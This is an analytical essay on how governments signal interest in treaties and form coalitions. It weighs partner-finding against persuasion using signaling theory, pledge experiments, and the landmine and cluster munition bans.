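Like treaty sponsors, employers want to know who is really interested. An employer may have hundreds of applicants and time for about twenty interviews, but an applicant can write "you are my first choice!" to every employer. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) notes that such claims aren't credible. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has therefore let new economists send a signal of interest to at most two employers. The signal is free and commits the applicant to nothing, but it is informative because an applicant who sends one to an employer has one fewer left for the others.

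Coles, Kushnir and Niederle (2013), in *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets*, show how signals can help using an example with two firms and two workers. Each firm makes one offer, and nobody knows the others' preferences. Without signals, each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. Half the time both choose the same worker, leaving the other worker and one firm unmatched, so there are 1.5 matches on average. If each worker sends one signal, to the firm she prefers, and firms make offers to workers who have signaled to them, the firms compete for the same worker less often and the average rises to 1.75. Workers gain from this, but firms may not, because a firm that responds to a signal can take the worker another firm wanted most. There is also always a babbling equilibrium, in which firms ignore the signals. In *Harmful Signaling in Matching Markets*, Kushnir shows that signals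 can do harm when nearly all workers have the same well-known preferences, because one firm learns something from a signal that the other firms don't know, and they fail to coordinate.

Signals do seem to get attention. American medical graduates can now signal interest in a limited number of residency programs. In the 2022 urology match, programs invited 51% of the applicants who had signaled them to interview and 10% of other applicants, according to figures cited in *Program Signaling and Geographic Preferences in the United States Residency Match*. For internal medicine, *Outcomes of the Internal Medicine Supplemental Application* reports that applicants were 2.95 times as likely to get an invitation from a program they had signaled. Some of this gap must come from applicants signaling where they already had a good chance. It is unclear how many signals are too many. Family medicine allows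 5 and orthopaedic surgery 30, as *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025) points out, and each signal presumably means less when there are 30.

Governments can declare support for as many treaties as they like, and join as many, but some of their means of showing support are scarce. A president gets one speech in the General Debate each year, and every paragraph about a treaty displaces one about something else. A small UN mission has only a few diplomats, so working on one draft leaves them less time for others. Co-sponsorship is worth following up when it comes from a government that seldom sponsors anything, but it reveals little when the government co-sponsors nearly everything.

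### Whom to approach first

In the five-state example, all the states spoke at once, but a keen state could first approach another privately. If that state is also keen, the two need only one more among the remaining three. The chance that at least one of those three is keen is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so investing is now worth 5 × 0.784 − 3 = 0.92 to each of the two, instead of −0.38. They can then announce that they are going ahead, and any other keen state can join knowing that the effort will succeed.

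The choice of the first partner can matter a great deal. James Sebenius of Harvard Business School recommends planning backwards from the party that is hardest to win over. The negotiator asks whose prior agreement would make that party most likely to say yes, then asks the same about those parties, until it is clear where to begin. *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, gives the example of the 1990 coalition against Iraq. The United States deliberately left out Israel, seemingly its strongest ally in the region, and began with other states, because many Arab states might have stayed out if Israel had formally joined.

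Theory gives no simple rule about whether to approach strong or weak parties first. Reisinger and Münster, in *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, study a negotiator who deals with two parties in turn. The total gain is highest if the negotiator starts with the stronger bargainer. But when an agreement with one party benefits the other, as is often the case with treaties, the negotiator frequently gains more for itself by starting with the weaker one. A sponsor that starts with small, friendly states may therefore be acting in its own interest, even if the group would gain more if it approached a major power first.

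A sponsor that issues an open call for support gives up control over the order in which it approaches governments, because they all hear the call at the same time. But when the sponsor badly needs particular partners, an open call avoids revealing which ones. Henke (2017) argues that governments invited into American-led military coalitions often understand how much the United States wants their troops, and demand more in return. An open call also fits fairly well with a planned sequence of approaches, since working backwards to plan the sequence requires knowing what each government wants, and governments' earlier public statements are an obvious source.

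### What states reveal about their terms

Other states may know that a state wants a treaty without knowing which treaty it would ratify. In *The limits of information revelation in multilateral negotiations*, Morrow and Cope (2021) study what negotiating states would be willing to reveal about this. They use mechanism design, a branch of game theory that works out which rules could get people to disclose what they know. They find that states will reveal how they would like to trade one issue off against another, but not the minimum terms they need in order to ratify.

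One government may be unable to ratify a treaty without a ten-year transition period, while another would like ten years but would ratify with none. Both will say they need ten. If the sponsor grants the request, it may weaken the treaty unnecessarily, but if it refuses, it may lose a member. Morrow and Cope conclude that negotiations can't always reveal which kind of state is asking.

One reason for states to be honest about trade-offs is that stating a trade-off means ranking issues. A government can exaggerate how much it cares about everything, but it can't rank everything first. If it pretends to care more about inspections than about the transition period, it may get strict inspections and no transition. Morrow and Cope's 2018 draft makes the more general point that a state that imitates another type of state risks prompting changes to the treaty that it doesn't want. Similarly, in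 *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024), Trager cites a 2007 result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that cheap talk can be informative about several issues together even where it would convey nothing about a single one.

The 2018 draft also finds that states strongly for or against a treaty readily reveal their positions. The Dutch explanation of vote on the nuclear ban fits this finding. The Netherlands could hardly have joined that treaty in any form it was likely to take, so it lost little by stating its position precisely. States in the middle are harder to read, and they are often the ones whose ratification a treaty's sponsor most needs to predict.

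### Telling partners from well-wishers

A statement that almost any government could make is nearly useless to a sponsor trying to sort states. "We support effective international rules" fits a strict treaty, a weak one and no treaty at all. If a government says that inspections matter more to it than an early deadline, it rules out some drafts, and it has reason to mean what it says. But more detail isn't always better. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a biased sender has to be vague to be believed at all, and an exact figure for what a state must have is probably a bargaining demand.

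The statement should also be harder to make for a state that doesn't mean it. In the five-state example, a reluctant state sounds supportive to collect a reward of 0.2. If announcing support also imposes a burden, such as having to send an expert to a working group, a reluctant state will stay silent once that burden exceeds 0.2. A keen state would accept a burden of up to 0.89, because announcing support brings it the same reward and also makes it more likely that there will be three supporters. If the burden is between those two figures, only keen states announce support, and the list is accurate again. Strictly, this is no longer cheap talk. The burden can come from an angry industry or a disappointed ally instead of the sponsor, as long as it doesn't deter the keen states as well.

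Finally, governments that have never dealt with each other on the subject need to be able to see the statement. The UN's members form 18,528 possible pairs, too many to sound out privately, and the likeliest partners may be governments that the sponsor would not have thought to contact. Private answers also reach only the state that asked. If states B and C each tell state A in confidence that they are interested, A knows that there are three interested states, but B and C still think they may be alone with A. The three will not all invest until each knows that there are three.

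A government's public statement may misrepresent how much it supports a treaty, because allies and the press are watching. A keen government may sound sceptical to avoid displeasing an ally, while a reluctant one may sound keen to get a good headline. Open declarations are especially likely to overstate support, because they are very visible and signing one requires little of a government. A sponsor with sixty signatures could learn more by asking each signatory for a small contribution, perhaps a share of the bill for the first conference, and counting how many pay.

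## How can one tell whether statements find partners or change minds?

A government may say nothing about a proposed treaty one year, sound doubtful the next, and co-sponsor a resolution supporting it the year after. The treaty's supporters may have convinced it, or it may have wanted the treaty all along, provided that enough other governments did too, and needed two years to find out whether they did. Its public record would be the same in both cases, so an observer needs other evidence to distinguish them.

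### What each explanation predicts

If statements mainly help states find partners, each government's goals should stay much the same while it learns more about what others want. States that speak early, including some that had little to do with each other before, should later act together, for instance by co-sponsoring a draft. The wording of their statements should show which governments would accept a strict treaty and which only want a debate. We should also see officials notice a promising statement and then call the ministry that made it.

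If statements persuade, governments should change their positions after hearing arguments, and those that heard the most should change the most. They should sometimes do so even when the arguments come from a state with contrary interests. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener has only the sender's word. But a state that argues a weapon mostly kills civilians can provide casualty records for others to check, so it matters less which state makes the argument.

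States may also follow their bloc, accept payment for their support, or speak for an audience at home. Each of these would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What happens to positions | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Partner-finding | Conditions for joining stay the same | Early speakers act together later, even across blocs |
| Persuasion | Conditions for joining change after exposure to arguments | Some states move toward a view that their rivals argued for |
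| Bloc discipline | Members move at the same time | Near-identical wording within the bloc |
| Side payments | Support rises and falls with aid, trade or security terms | Private deals shortly before a change of position |
| Domestic display | Positions follow elections and news at home | Prominent speeches, but few staff for the drafting |

Some of these signs are weaker evidence than they seem. France and Germany often co-sponsor the same drafts, but they already coordinate through the European Union and hardly need speeches to find each other. Co-sponsorship by Norway and Kenya would be better evidence that statements help states find partners. A change of position doesn't prove persuasion. In the two-state example, state A switches from waiting to preparing even though its payoffs stay the same. A government may also have been persuaded even if its public position never changes, because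 its officials may have heard the arguments in private before it first spoke publicly.

A government's conditions for joining are better evidence. Had it known at the outset who else would join, a government that was only looking for partners would have said yes, while one that later changed its mind would still have said no. Governments sometimes state their conditions in explanations of vote, as the Netherlands did on the nuclear ban. A state that repeats the same conditions for years and joins once a draft meets them didn't need persuading. If it drops a condition that the draft still doesn't meet, it has changed its mind, though possibly because it was offered aid.

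Deals of this kind are hard to rule out. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note that some countries seem to have used bilateral deals to spur less motivated ones into action. This is a common reading of the joint announcement on emission cuts that the United States and China made before the Paris climate conference. Such an announcement may influence other countries by setting an example, by showing what two large emitters will do, or by putting pressure on them.

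### Can diplomats win an argument?

Many political scientists think that the partner-finding account leaves out arguing, which diplomats plainly do. Thomas Risse (2000), in *Let's Argue!*, distinguishes arguing from the more familiar behaviours of pursuing fixed goals and following norms. States that argue question each other's claims about what is true and right. They are prepared to give up their own view, and even their idea of their own interests, if someone has a better argument. The discussion helps to form their preferences, so these aren't fixed in advance for others to discover.

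One of Risse's cases is German unification. The Soviet Union had long opposed NATO membership for a united Germany. At a summit in Washington in May 1990, George H. W. Bush pointed out that the Helsinki principles, which both countries had endorsed, allow every state to choose its own alliances. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that this applied to Germany too, to the dismay of his own advisers. Gorbachev conceded a major point to a rival just after hearing an argument for it, as the persuasion account predicts. However, the Soviet Union badly needed money, and West Germany was arranging billions of marks in credits that summer. Bush's argument may have convinced Gorbachev or just given him a respectable reason to accept something he could no longer prevent.

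The creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, is harder to explain without persuasion. States adopted its statute in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to 7. The result surprised many observers, since major powers, above all the United States, had opposed the plans, and members would give up a good deal of sovereignty for uncertain benefits. The court might also one day try their own officials. *The Discursive Process of Legalization* (Deitelhoff 2009) attributes the court's creation to persuasion within the negotiations, defined as a shift in states' interests.

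Still, parts of this story are consistent with states finding partners rather than changing their minds. The court's supporters called themselves the like-minded group, and such a group can grow as states that already share its views discover it. Britain joined before the Rome conference, but only after the 1997 election brought in a Labour government, so the change of government explains its move at least as well as persuasion does. The United States voted no after hearing years of argument. The best evidence for Deitelhoff's view that persuasion worked would be governments that dropped their objections while staying in office and getting nothing in return.

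Nobody can observe whether a negotiator is sincerely open to argument. Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) conclude that researchers don't need to know this, and should study the settings in which arguments can make a difference. Arguing differs from bargaining, in which two sides make offers and threats, because both sides appeal to a third element, such as a shared standard or an audience. If they are right, positions should move more in a session where outsiders can judge the arguments than in a closed meeting between two delegations, a prediction researchers could test without knowing whether the negotiators are sincere.

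But an audience can also make a government give way without convincing it. *Arguing with law* discusses research on how governments use arguments to get what they want without persuasion. It applies this research to American efforts to secure immunity from the International Criminal Court, and holds that legal arguments are especially powerful because audiences regard them as legitimate. A government that yields to such an argument may not have changed its mind. Evidence that arguments affect outcomes is therefore easier to find than evidence that they change what states want.

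### Why a cascade can look like either

The best-known theory of how states come to share a new standard is the norm life cycle, set out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). The paper defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. First, committed individuals and organisations try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. Once enough governments have adopted it, a norm cascade begins, in which others follow quickly, often without pressure at home. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it, as with the protection of medical staff in war.

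Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at no less than about one third of all states. They added that some states matter more than others, either because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them or because they have moral standing. They acknowledged that nobody had yet explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. Many norms never reach that point, including temperance, which had many of the same campaigners as the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage.

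Women's suffrage is their main example. By 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Conference, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those that then existed. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards some acted without it. Partner-finding explains this poorly, because a country doesn't need partners to let women vote. Influence from abroad is a more plausible explanation, although many countries wrote new constitutions after the Second World War and might have included women's suffrage anyway.

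A treaty is different, because its value to each state usually depends on who else joins. Suppose 60 states each have a fixed rule for when to endorse a ban. Twelve will endorse it whatever the others do, 8 will once at least 10 others have, 20 more will once at least 20 have, and the last 20 never will. The count rises from 12 to 20 to 40, then stops. A graph of endorsements would show a slow start, a tipping point at one third of the states and then a cascade, even though no state changed its mind. Persuasion could produce the same graph if the first 12 states convinced 8 others, and those 20 then convinced another 20.

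The final count is also a poor guide to what states want. If one of the eight states in the second group would never endorse the ban, the count stops at 19 instead of 40. An observer might conclude that the campaign had persuaded no one, when 20 states were waiting for one more signature.

Pressure is a third possible cause of the same curve. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, states in a cascade join because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. A government that signs to avoid embarrassment has changed its decision, but not necessarily its opinion of the weapon or practice. Under the definition of persuasion used here, persuasion should therefore happen mostly in the slow first stage. The dramatic second stage is weaker evidence of it, although people often read such graphs the opposite way.

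The effect of a campaign's language is similarly ambiguous. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while they called it "female circumcision". They gained supporters when they changed the name and presented the practice as violence against women. The new wording seems to have changed minds, since the practice was the same, but it also helped the campaign find partners, because people who already cared about violence against women could now see the issue as theirs.

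The timing of a state's justifications may help show whether it has changed its mind. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the reasons governments give, such as the United States' explanation of why it had to keep landmines in South Korea. A government that starts to excuse a practice it never used to mention has noticed that others disapprove. If officials also give the new reasons in internal papers they don't expect outsiders to read, it is much more likely that they have been persuaded.

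### Pledges among players who stand to lose money

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether talk makes a difference by letting some groups talk and keeping others silent. But because they also set how much money players receive for each outcome, experiments are a fair test of whether talk helps players find partners and a poor test of whether it persuades them. Talk can change what players expect of each other, or make them feel obliged to keep their word, but it can't change the payments.

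In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues put 240 German students into groups of six. Each player had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund had less than €120 at the end, everyone in the group had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money. A computer chose the payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it made all six players pay €2 a round. In the other half, it created poor and rich players by making three pay €4 a round and three pay nothing.

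Some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they meant to pay. Nothing held them to it. Among the equal groups, 7 of 10 reached the target with pledges and 5 of 10 without. Among the unequal groups, the figures were 6 of 10 and 2 of 10. On average players came very close to paying what they had announced, and a player who paid much more or less was less likely to be in a successful group. With only ten groups of each kind, chance could account for some of the improvement. (For the unequal groups, a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.085, so the result misses the usual standard of 0.05.)

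Players gained only a little more from success than from failure. In an equal group, a player who paid €2 every round ended with €20 if the group succeeded. If everyone stopped paying after the third round, each could expect €17. Pledges therefore seem to have helped players who had a modest reason to cooperate and a strong reason to worry about what the others would do. Early payments by rich players seem to have mattered too. In the first round in which players could choose, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed.

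In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that whether players keep their pledges depends heavily on the incentives. Their experiment put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for 10 cents each and ten more for €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to everyone in the group, and everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. In some groups the threshold was instead an unknown number between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

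When the players know that the threshold is 150 and the other nine buy 15 chips each, the tenth can pay €6 for 15 chips and avoid losing €15, so keeping a pledge of 15 pays. When they don't know the threshold, the group can reach 100 with cheap chips alone, but that does nothing to avert the loss. Each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents. The ten players together therefore gain €2 from each further chip, but the buyer gets back only 20 cents, so everyone would like the others to buy the expensive chips.

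The students behaved much as these incentives suggest. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single player broke a pledge. With an unknown threshold, about four in five players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, and all 20 groups suffered the loss. In the ten groups that were unsure only of the threshold, the average proposal was 166 chips, and the average group pledged about 158 but bought only 77. Results did not differ significantly when players were also unsure how large the loss would be.

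This experiment shows that the same kind of pledge can be nearly worthless or almost perfectly reliable, depending on whether the speaker will want to keep it. It doesn't show how much difference talking made, because every group could communicate. Players who didn't know the threshold also tried to influence each other, without much success. They told the researchers that they saw their proposals as a way to motivate others, and some proposed less than 200 because they thought a lower figure would be more credible.

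In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether public scrutiny reduces broken pledges. They used a process modelled on the Paris Agreement, in which players could rate each other's pledges and contributions. The reviews affected what players proposed and pledged, but had little or no effect on what they contributed. This is some evidence against the theory that social pressure changes what people contribute, at least among strangers who will never meet again.

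One experiment comes close to comparing partner-finding with persuasion directly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a similar climate game in which players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected the game to go. Communication improved the results, even in culturally mixed groups, because it kept cooperative players cooperating when the group had fallen behind. Real free riders did not respond to it. The paper concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That is what partner-finding predicts, but the game left little room for persuasion, because a free rider who understood the rules already knew which choice paid best.

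### What kind of message helps

Signing an open declaration amounts to sending a yes-or-no message, while delegates in a working group can say whatever they like. *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2017) compared both kinds of message in groups of three. Each player privately knew their own cost of contributing, and everyone in the group benefited if at least two contributed. Before deciding, players in some groups could send only a yes or a no, some sent a number from a longer list, and others chatted freely by text.

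Only free chat produced significant gains over silence. This fits the mixed results Palfrey and Rosenthal got from yes-or-no messages in 1991. It suggests that a list of signatories is not enough, and that states also need to talk about who will do what. But people who chat freely can promise, explain, joke and scold, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the information in their messages from those of their arguments, or of getting to know each other a little.

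### A threat that should have made no difference

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested cheap talk between opponents by having students play a game in which a defender faces eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decides whether to enter, and if one enters, the defender fights or gives way. One defender in three is strong and prefers to fight. The others would rather give way, but may fight early to scare off later challengers, who can see how the defender has behaved. After five repetitions of the game, the researchers let the defender tell each challenger whether it would fight. Later challengers did not see this message, so a bluff could not damage the defender's reputation.

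In the first round, 83% of challengers entered when there was no communication, but only 38% did after a threat. In theory the threat should have conveyed nothing, because every defender should threaten to fight. Most of the effect was gone after the second round, once challengers could judge defenders by their actions, but a threat still reduced entry from 95% to 85% when the defender had already given way to a challenger.

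Tingley and Walter favor the explanation that some students understood the game badly, and that a threat showed that the defender was not one of them. They suspect that state leaders vary as much in skill as students do. But the students always played without messages first, and may have become more careful with experience. In any case, the threats changed what challengers expected rather than what they wanted, which is closer to what happens when states signal their type.

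Threats also affected the defenders who made them. The same people were 16% more likely to fight in the first round if they could first say that they would, although the result is only borderline significant. People like to be consistent, and governments may too. A state may therefore hold to its position partly because it has stated it, which complicates the test of stable positions.

### How far students can stand in for states

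A student in an experiment decides alone, in an hour, for a few euros, while a government has to answer to voters and decide through ministries that disagree. It may not know what a treaty would cost, and it will meet the same governments again next year. Some of these differences, particularly the prospect of meeting again, should make governments' statements more reliable than students'. Others should make them less reliable, since a foreign minister can promise something that parliament won't fund.

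Diplomats may also be harder to persuade. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports a survey at the 2015 Paris conference in which policymakers estimated how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100, saw climate models' projections, and estimated again. They gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. A group of business students started from similar estimates but moved closer to the models. The negotiators moved further toward the models when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range.

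Professionals only partly changed their beliefs, even though this was good evidence from a source with no obvious stake in the negotiations. Arguments from a rival delegation would presumably persuade them less. So experiments with students may, if anything, exaggerate how readily negotiators change their beliefs. These experiments are better evidence about mechanisms, such as people keeping a pledge that took no sacrifice to make when keeping it benefits them, than about how often governments are in that situation.

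### Speeches and stated positions as data

Records of real diplomacy avoid the problem of stand-ins. Baturo and colleagues' collection of UN General Debate speeches lets researchers measure how similar two governments' speeches are and how this changes from year to year. However, most simple measures of similarity detect shared subjects more easily than shared opinions. Two governments that quarrel about Cyprus will both use the word "Cyprus" often. To find coalitions, an observer has to know what each speaker proposes, which usually requires careful reading or a method that separates support from opposition.

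The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which publishes daily summaries of UN environmental negotiations, is a more direct source for climate talks. It often notes which delegations supported a proposal and which opposed it. Researchers can code these notes into a network of agreements and disagreements, then check whether states that backed each other's proposals early on later formed a group. The summaries cover what delegates say in the negotiating room, so they leave out agreements made in private.

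States in the same group tend to express similar positions, which could happen for several reasons. *Institutional Roots of International Alliances* (Genovese, McAlexander and Urpelainen, 2023) examines how party groupings relate to similarity of position at the climate talks. A state may join a group because it already agrees with the members, which is partner-finding. It may come to agree with them after years of shared meetings, which is closer to persuasion. Or it may keep its own view and read out the group's text. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare a state's statements from before and after it joined, preferably including those it made for itself as well as those made through the group.

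States' existing ties also offer one of the clearest ways to test what their public statements do. Davis and Liu (2026) use military alliances and shared memberships of international organisations from 1961 to 2014 to group states by their place in the network, from highly connected to isolated, and ask how these roles affect collective action. Well-connected governments have many chances to sound each other out in private, so if public statements help states find partners, they should make the most difference between states with few ties. If statements mostly reflect bloc discipline, they should predict joint action best where ties are strongest.

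Without such a comparison, correlations can badly mislead. Suppose that of 100 pairs of states that sound alike, 30 later co-sponsor a draft, while only 10 of 100 pairs that sound different do. Bloc membership could explain the whole difference, even though speaking alike appears to triple the chance of acting together. Suppose that 80 of the pairs that sound alike share a bloc and none of the pairs that sound different do. Suppose also that 35% of pairs within a bloc co-sponsor whatever they say, as do 10% of all other pairs. Then 28 + 2 = 30 of the pairs that sound alike would co-sponsor, and 10 of the pairs that sound different, exactly as observed, although the speeches had no effect.

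The order of events doesn't show whether a statement had any effect either. If two governments call for a treaty in September and table a draft in October, they seem to have started working together after speaking, but their diplomats may have planned both in June. A dozen governments may also give similar speeches within months because a drought, a war or a new weapon alarmed them all, without any of them having listened to another. Looking only at statements may miss the governments most open to persuasion, since those may be the ones that choose to stay quiet.

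Archives can sometimes show why a government changed its position, as with the Russian diplomat who wrote down why his government dropped the idea of war in 1876, but they usually open decades too late to help anyone planning a treaty. Chance arrangements, such as seating in the UN General Assembly, can provide evidence sooner. Delegations sit in English alphabetical order, so a government's neighbours have little to do with its policies. Neighbours that co-sponsored each other's drafts unusually often might only have found each other more easily. But if they also began to drop the same objections, while similar states across the room kept theirs, that would be hard to explain without persuasion.

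## How did the coalitions behind the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear bans form?

Since 1997, groups of states have adopted treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons outright. Each ban followed years of frustration in forums where one objection could block progress, and most of the states with the largest stocks did not join the treaties. Dated lists of supporters from several stages show who spoke up early, who joined later and who dropped out. Private meetings are harder to date, but attendees have written about some of them.

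### Landmines

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on arms such as booby traps and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, and in recent years they have used it to discuss autonomous weapons. A review of its landmine rules opened in Vienna in September 1995, adjourned without agreement and resumed in Geneva the next year. By the time it closed on 3 May 1996, members had tightened the rules but not banned the mines. More than 40 states already supported a total ban, according to Maslen and Herby's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998).

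People knew this because campaigners were counting. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations, kept a list of governments that had publicly called for a ban. During the January 1996 session it invited governments on the list to a small meeting in Geneva. Only a handful came, but they met again in the spring, and as the review closed Canada announced that it would host a conference of pro-ban states. In this case the public statements came before the private contact, since campaigners invited governments because of what they had said. (Disarmament diplomats in Geneva see each other constantly, so some of them presumably knew already.)

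Canada let governments decide for themselves whether to join the coalition by circulating a draft of the final declaration before the Ottawa conference in October 1996. States that could accept the draft attended as participants, and 24 others attended as observers. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *International Strategy Conference* gives the number of participants as 50 and calls them the "Ottawa Group", while the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* counts 48 that agreed to the declaration. The declaration called for a legally binding ban as soon as possible, which left room for considerable disagreement. The United States was a participant but has never joined the treaty.

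Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the conference by inviting all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Maslen and Herby, who represented the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) at the later negotiations, recall that the invitation surprised the governments in the room. Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban. In February 1997, 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna, and in April 121 met in Bonn to discuss verification.

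In June, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, but only 97 signed the Brussels Declaration. The signatories forwarded Austria's latest draft treaty to a negotiating conference in Oslo and reaffirmed the aim of signing the treaty by December. Only states that supported the declaration could vote in Oslo, where two thirds of them could settle any point on which they could not reach consensus. All other states were observers.

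A core group of governments from several regions had been meeting informally since the winter, so the Brussels Declaration did little to help the leading states find each other. According to a history published by the Bulgarian government, Austria sent its third draft to this group on 28 April and issued a revised version more widely on 14 May. From the declaration, the core group learned how many other states would negotiate on the basis of the Austrian draft.

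The United States came to Oslo in September with several demands, including exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines packed together with other weapons. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that Canada's prime minister and President Clinton discussed by telephone whether Washington might drop every demand except a long deferral period. The other states would not accept the exceptions and finished the treaty before the three weeks were up. The United States could have blocked the text in the CCW, but in Oslo it could only decline to sign. That December, 121 governments signed, according to Maslen and Herby.

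### Did the landmine campaign change minds?

Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) is the best-known account of the landmine ban as a case of persuasion. Price argues that campaigners changed how states saw their own interests. They publicised the injuries mines caused and presented a ban as an extension of rules that states already accepted, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. They also kept asking governments to justify their mines in public, which Price calls a transnational Socratic method. This shifted the burden of proof from the weapon's critics to the governments defending it.

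Some governments gave up their mines before there was a treaty to join, which supports Price's argument. Belgium banned them by law in 1995, and Germany renounced them in the spring of 1996. A government that wanted a ban only if enough others joined would have kept its mines until it knew they would.

There is also some evidence that arguments changed states' positions during the negotiations. The CCW defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, which could allow a government to keep a mine by saying that it had another main purpose. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted the word "primarily" removed. Maslen and Herby report that opinion in Vienna was about evenly divided, but that more and more states came to favour a clearer definition over the following months. Austria dropped the word from its second draft, and it stayed out. Maslen and Herby worked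 for one of the organisations making the arguments, so they may overstate the effect those arguments had.

Other changes had more to do with elections. Britain and France both moved closer to a ban in 1997, soon after voters replaced their governments. Campaigners may have persuaded the incoming parties earlier, but the governments that had heard the arguments in Geneva were no longer in office. The United States heard as many arguments as any other country but kept its condition about Korea throughout.

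Persuasion seems to me to be the wrong word for much of what happened after October 1996.

About 50 governments supported a ban at that point, 97 endorsed the Brussels text eight months later, and 121 signed six months after that. As in the example of the 60 states, a list can grow this quickly without any government changing its mind. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) describes quick norm cascades behind both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties, despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. The first 40 declarations are harder to explain without persuasion. The campaign's list then let the governments that had made them find each other.

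### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters up to several hundred bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. The fullest account of how states came to ban it is UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, by John Borrie, who attended many of the meetings and sometimes advised the organisers. He clearly sympathises with them, but he records many private contacts that official documents leave out.

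From late 2005 a Norwegian diplomat, Steffen Kongstad, met other CCW delegations at informal lunches in Geneva, where they sounded each other out. The regulars came from Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. In September 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden formally asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. Five of these six were lunch regulars, so most of the group had formed before the proposal. Norway didn't co-sponsor it, because it wanted to be free to start a process elsewhere, so the list of sponsors left out the government that went on to lead the ban.

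Some governments changed their minds that year, mainly because of the war in Lebanon. Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of fighting in August. A few weeks later Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance there, showed CCW delegates slides of unexploded bomblets in village centres, trees and homes. Borrie writes that even the governments asking for new rules had mostly been thinking of more reliable weapons and a ban on using them in populated areas. As Clark's findings reached capitals, these governments began to doubt that such measures would be enough. In New Zealand a cabinet reshuffle also helped by putting one minister in charge of both defence and disarmament.

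Other governments' speeches played little part in this persuasion. Most national statements at the same CCW session didn't mention Lebanon, and neither did the European Union's joint statement on explosive remnants of war.

On the last day of the CCW's next review, in November 2006, Sweden presented a declaration on behalf of 25 states, fewer than a quarter of the members. The text, reprinted in Human Rights Watch's *Declaration on Cluster Munitions* (2006), called for a ban on cluster munitions that pose serious humanitarian hazards, for example because they are unreliable or inaccurate. Britain had meanwhile negotiated a much weaker proposal with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The proposal was only to continue discussions, and the members adopted it. The head of the British delegation later said that Britain had put its coalition together in less than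 five days.

Norway had announced the day before that it would hold its own conference in Oslo, and it used the 25 names as its first invitation list. Most of the 25 had not been regulars at the lunches, so the declaration identified supporters outside the existing group. But 14 belonged to the European Union, where they had been arguing about the same subject for months, so they hardly needed a declaration to find each other. Peru is a better example of a partner that the list helped to identify. Borrie calls it "a mildly unknown quantity" to the organisers, yet it hosted the next conference in May 2007 and joined the core group.

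### The Oslo Declaration

The Norwegian Government (2006) addressed its invitation to countries "prepared to develop a new legally binding international instrument" and hoped about 30 would come. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Final List of Participants* (2007) lists 49, including all 25 from November. Japan and Poland, which had defended their stocks in the CCW, had insisted on coming. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away.

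The *Oslo Declaration* (Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions, 2007) committed states to conclude a treaty by 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". It didn't specify which ones those were, so Ireland and Mexico could read it as covering all cluster munitions, and Britain as covering only those it called "dumb". Kongstad and his Mexican colleague Pablo Macedo had cut the draft down to a text they hoped many countries would find impossible to refuse. The head of the Swiss delegation told Swissinfo that the text was "much in the vein of" the November declaration.

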